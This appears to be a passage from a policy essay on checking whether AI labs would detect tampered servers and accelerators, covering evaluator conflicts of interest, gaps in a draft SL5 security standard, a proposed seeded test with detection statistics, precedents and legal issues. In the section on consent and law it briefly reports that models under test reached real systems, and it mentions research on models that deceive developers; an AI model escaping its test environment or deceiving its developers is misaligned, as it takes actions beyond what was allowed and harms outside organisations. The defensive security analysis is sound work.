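Evaluators' financial ties to the labs are another difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. Yet its first choice was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such business ties. Accenture is too large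 to depend on one AI lab, but it has an interest in preserving the partnership.

Six METR employees work inside Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell sells security services, but his objection is reasonable, and six people would have even more trouble checking a cluster of 12,500 servers from dozens of suppliers.

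### What the draft SL5 standard leaves to the lab

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to a published procedure for checking a lab's accelerators. It would require the lab to test a sample before accepting a delivery, inspect critical components, and certify its own secure buildings.

The sample test checks only that the chip's security features work, and an implant could leave them intact. The NIST control that the draft supplements is broader. It tells organizations to look for evidence of tampering, including malicious code and backdoors, and mentions X-rays and simulated attacks among the methods. Under the control, the organization's own staff or "independent, external entities" can do the work, so a lab that follows both documents would have to look for tampering but could do so without outsiders.

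The inspection rule is similarly loose. NIST's text lets an organization inspect at random, on a schedule or when something looks suspicious, such as a change in packaging, factory or seller. The draft's guidance doesn't give a number or frequency, so a lab that X-rays ten boards a year and one that X-rays ten thousand could both claim to comply.

The draft's certification rule applies to buildings. It borrows the construction standards for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets, but the lab's chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government official, approves the result. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation."

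The draft raises this doubt only about buildings. It requires network encryptors with cryptographic modules validated to a US government standard, but it has no certificate that a server or accelerator is free of tampering. The doubt would be more serious if a lab had to certify that itself. An inspector can measure a wall's radio shielding and compare the result with a published figure, but no published figure defines a clean server. The officer signing the certificate would also work for the company that would have to reject a suspect delivery and delay its next model.

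People from the labs helped write the draft. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, Anthropic's deputy security chief and Irregular's chief technology officer, though they don't necessarily endorse it. Industry often helps write technical standards, and few other people know the subject, but the labs' involvement is still a good reason to have someone else check compliance.

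### The seeded test

A tester who can't prove that a delivery is clean can measure whether the lab would notice if it weren't. In a seeded test, the tester puts harmless altered units into ordinary deliveries and counts how many the lab finds. It would work roughly like this:

1. The lab and the tester agree on a claim, such as "we would notice an added part on a server board within 30 days of delivery."
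2. The tester alters some machines harmlessly, for example by attaching a component that connects to nothing.
3. Someone outside the lab, such as a law firm, keeps a sealed list of the serial numbers.
4. The machines arrive among ordinary deliveries over several months, and the inspectors don't know when to expect them.
5. The tester compares the lab's findings with the list and removes every altered machine.

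The first step matches an approach that AI evaluators already favor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The paper is about models that deceive their developers, but a specific claim about server inspections is just as testable.

Suppose the lab finds each altered unit with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 20 is *p*²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

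*p* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

A lab with a detection rate below about 86% would therefore find all 20 less than one time in 20. Finding them all supports a rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. The bound falls quickly if the lab misses some:

| Altered units found, out of 20 | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | at least 86% |
| 19 | at least 78% |
| 15 | at least 54% |
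| 10 | at least 30% |

To support a rate of 95%, the lab would have to find 59 out of 59, and for 99% it would have to find 299 out of 299.

These figures apply only to the kind of alteration tested. A lab that finds 20 extra components has not shown that it can find altered firmware or a Trojan inside a chip. If the tester splits the 20 units evenly among four kinds of alteration and the lab finds every one, the five successes for each kind support a detection rate of only about 55%.

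The result depends on the lab's sampling as well as its inspectors' skill. If the lab opens a quarter of its servers and recognizes 90% of the altered ones it opens, it will find about 22% of all the altered servers, or four or five of the 20. The tester also has to count false alarms, because otherwise a lab could get a perfect score by rejecting every server.

Inspectors who find one altered unit may guess that a test is under way and look harder, which would inflate the score. It helps to spread the units over months and to tell inspectors that tests happen every year, so that they always have a reason to look.

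Most labs would probably do badly on this test today. Thiergart estimated informally in 2025 that most leading labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and that a few had begun on SL4. RAND doesn't ask labs to verify every device until SL4. A lab below that level may have nobody assigned to open and inspect servers, and would find any of the 20 only by accident, but learning this would justify the cost of the test.

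### Precedents

Nobody seems to have published a test that involved planting tampered hardware in server deliveries. The Bochum red team and DARPA's earlier program planted changes in chip designs, but their blue teams knew to look for tampering, while a lab's receiving staff usually wouldn't.

Airports and borders have better precedents for testing staff who don't expect it. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Many airports also use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the screener notices.

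In December 2005, investigators from the GAO, Congress's auditor, drove small amounts of radioactive material into the United States from Canada and Mexico. The radiation alarms went off at both crossings, but the investigators showed forged documents and the inspectors let them through. An alarm doesn't help if someone explains it away, so a tester should count the units that the lab removed from service. In a data center, the forged document might be a vendor's note saying that an extra part was an approved substitution.

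### Consent, warranties and the law

A tester needs permission from everyone whose property or staff the test involves. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of Linux, without their agreement, to see whether reviewers would notice. In 2021, one of the most senior maintainers banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

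Permission may not protect testers if it comes from the wrong party. In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings. Sheriff's deputies arrested two of the testers inside a county courthouse at night, and local officials disputed the state's right to authorize the break-in. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. A lab that rents servers has a similar problem, because it can't authorize anyone to open a machine that belongs to a provider such as Microsoft. The provider would have to agree, and the test would then measure the provider's inspections more than the lab's.

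Goods in transit also complicate testing. The seller may own them until they reach a point named in the contract, while the freight company has custody. A server that crosses a border with an undeclared part in it could lead to a false customs declaration. The tester could avoid most of these problems by altering the machines after they cross the last border, with the owner's written consent, but the test would then not cover earlier stages.

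Opening a server may void its warranty. American law restricts such terms for consumer products, but a company that buys data-center equipment is protected only by its contract. The vendor could build the altered units itself and keep the warranty in force, although its staff would then know about the test. The lab could also accept the risk. At an assumed $300,000 each, 20 servers cost $6 million, and the lab could use most of them afterward.

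The US law that protects chip layouts allows people to copy a layout to analyze it, but firmware licenses often forbid customers to reverse engineer the code. A tester who wants to examine the firmware on an altered unit should settle this with the vendor first.

The contract should also cover mistakes discovered later. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached real systems, and Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one faulty test scenario. Two of the organizations affected by Anthropic's models hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to ask, months afterwards, whether a faulty setup affected their own test. With seeded hardware, the equivalent mistake would be an altered server ending up in another customer's rack, so the sealed list should record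 each altered server's location until the tester gets it back.

### The skeptic's argument

A skeptic could accept all of this and still say that nobody can credibly test an AI lab's resistance to tampered hardware:

1. No tester sees every stage from design to disposal.
2. A tester can't seed an implant that nobody knows about.
3. Finding no implant proves little.
4. So a lab that passes has learned almost nothing about a capable state.

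The first premise is true, and will probably stay true while the chips come from Taiwan and the boards from several other countries. But a tester doesn't always need to see a stage to detect tampering there. An implant added in transit is still in the machine when it arrives, and a comparison with untouched machines of the same model could reveal it. Containment tests don't depend on the stage where the tampering happened. The premise matters most for Trojans in a chip's design, because no clean unit exists for comparison.

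The best reply to the second premise is that inspectors look for an implant's traces, such as an extra part, a changed hash or a chip that doesn't match its image, so they don't need to recognize the particular implant. A seeded test then gives at least a rough measure of how often they would find an unknown implant that leaves one of these traces. A state would try to leave fewer traces than the tester did, so the measured detection rate is probably too high for a real attack. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it, since a lab that misses an obvious extra part will very likely miss a well-hidden one.

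An intelligence agency could improve on this by supplying harmless copies of implants it has found. The tester wouldn't have to tell the lab what they were. But the agency might well refuse, because it would risk showing a rival service which of the rival's implants had been discovered.

The third premise depends on how good the search was, which a seeded test can measure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one machine in a lab's cluster contains an added part, and the lab searches and finds nothing. If the search would find such a part 10% of the time, the chance that one is there falls only to about 4.5%. If a seeded test has shown that the search would find it 86% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.7%.

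The skeptic can answer that the lab can't detect some implants. If half of that 5% comes from such implants, a clean result from a test that detects 86% of the rest lowers the chance only to about 2.9%, and even a perfect detection rate for the rest would leave it at about 2.6%. The undetectable share is a guess, and the people best placed to estimate it work for intelligence agencies.
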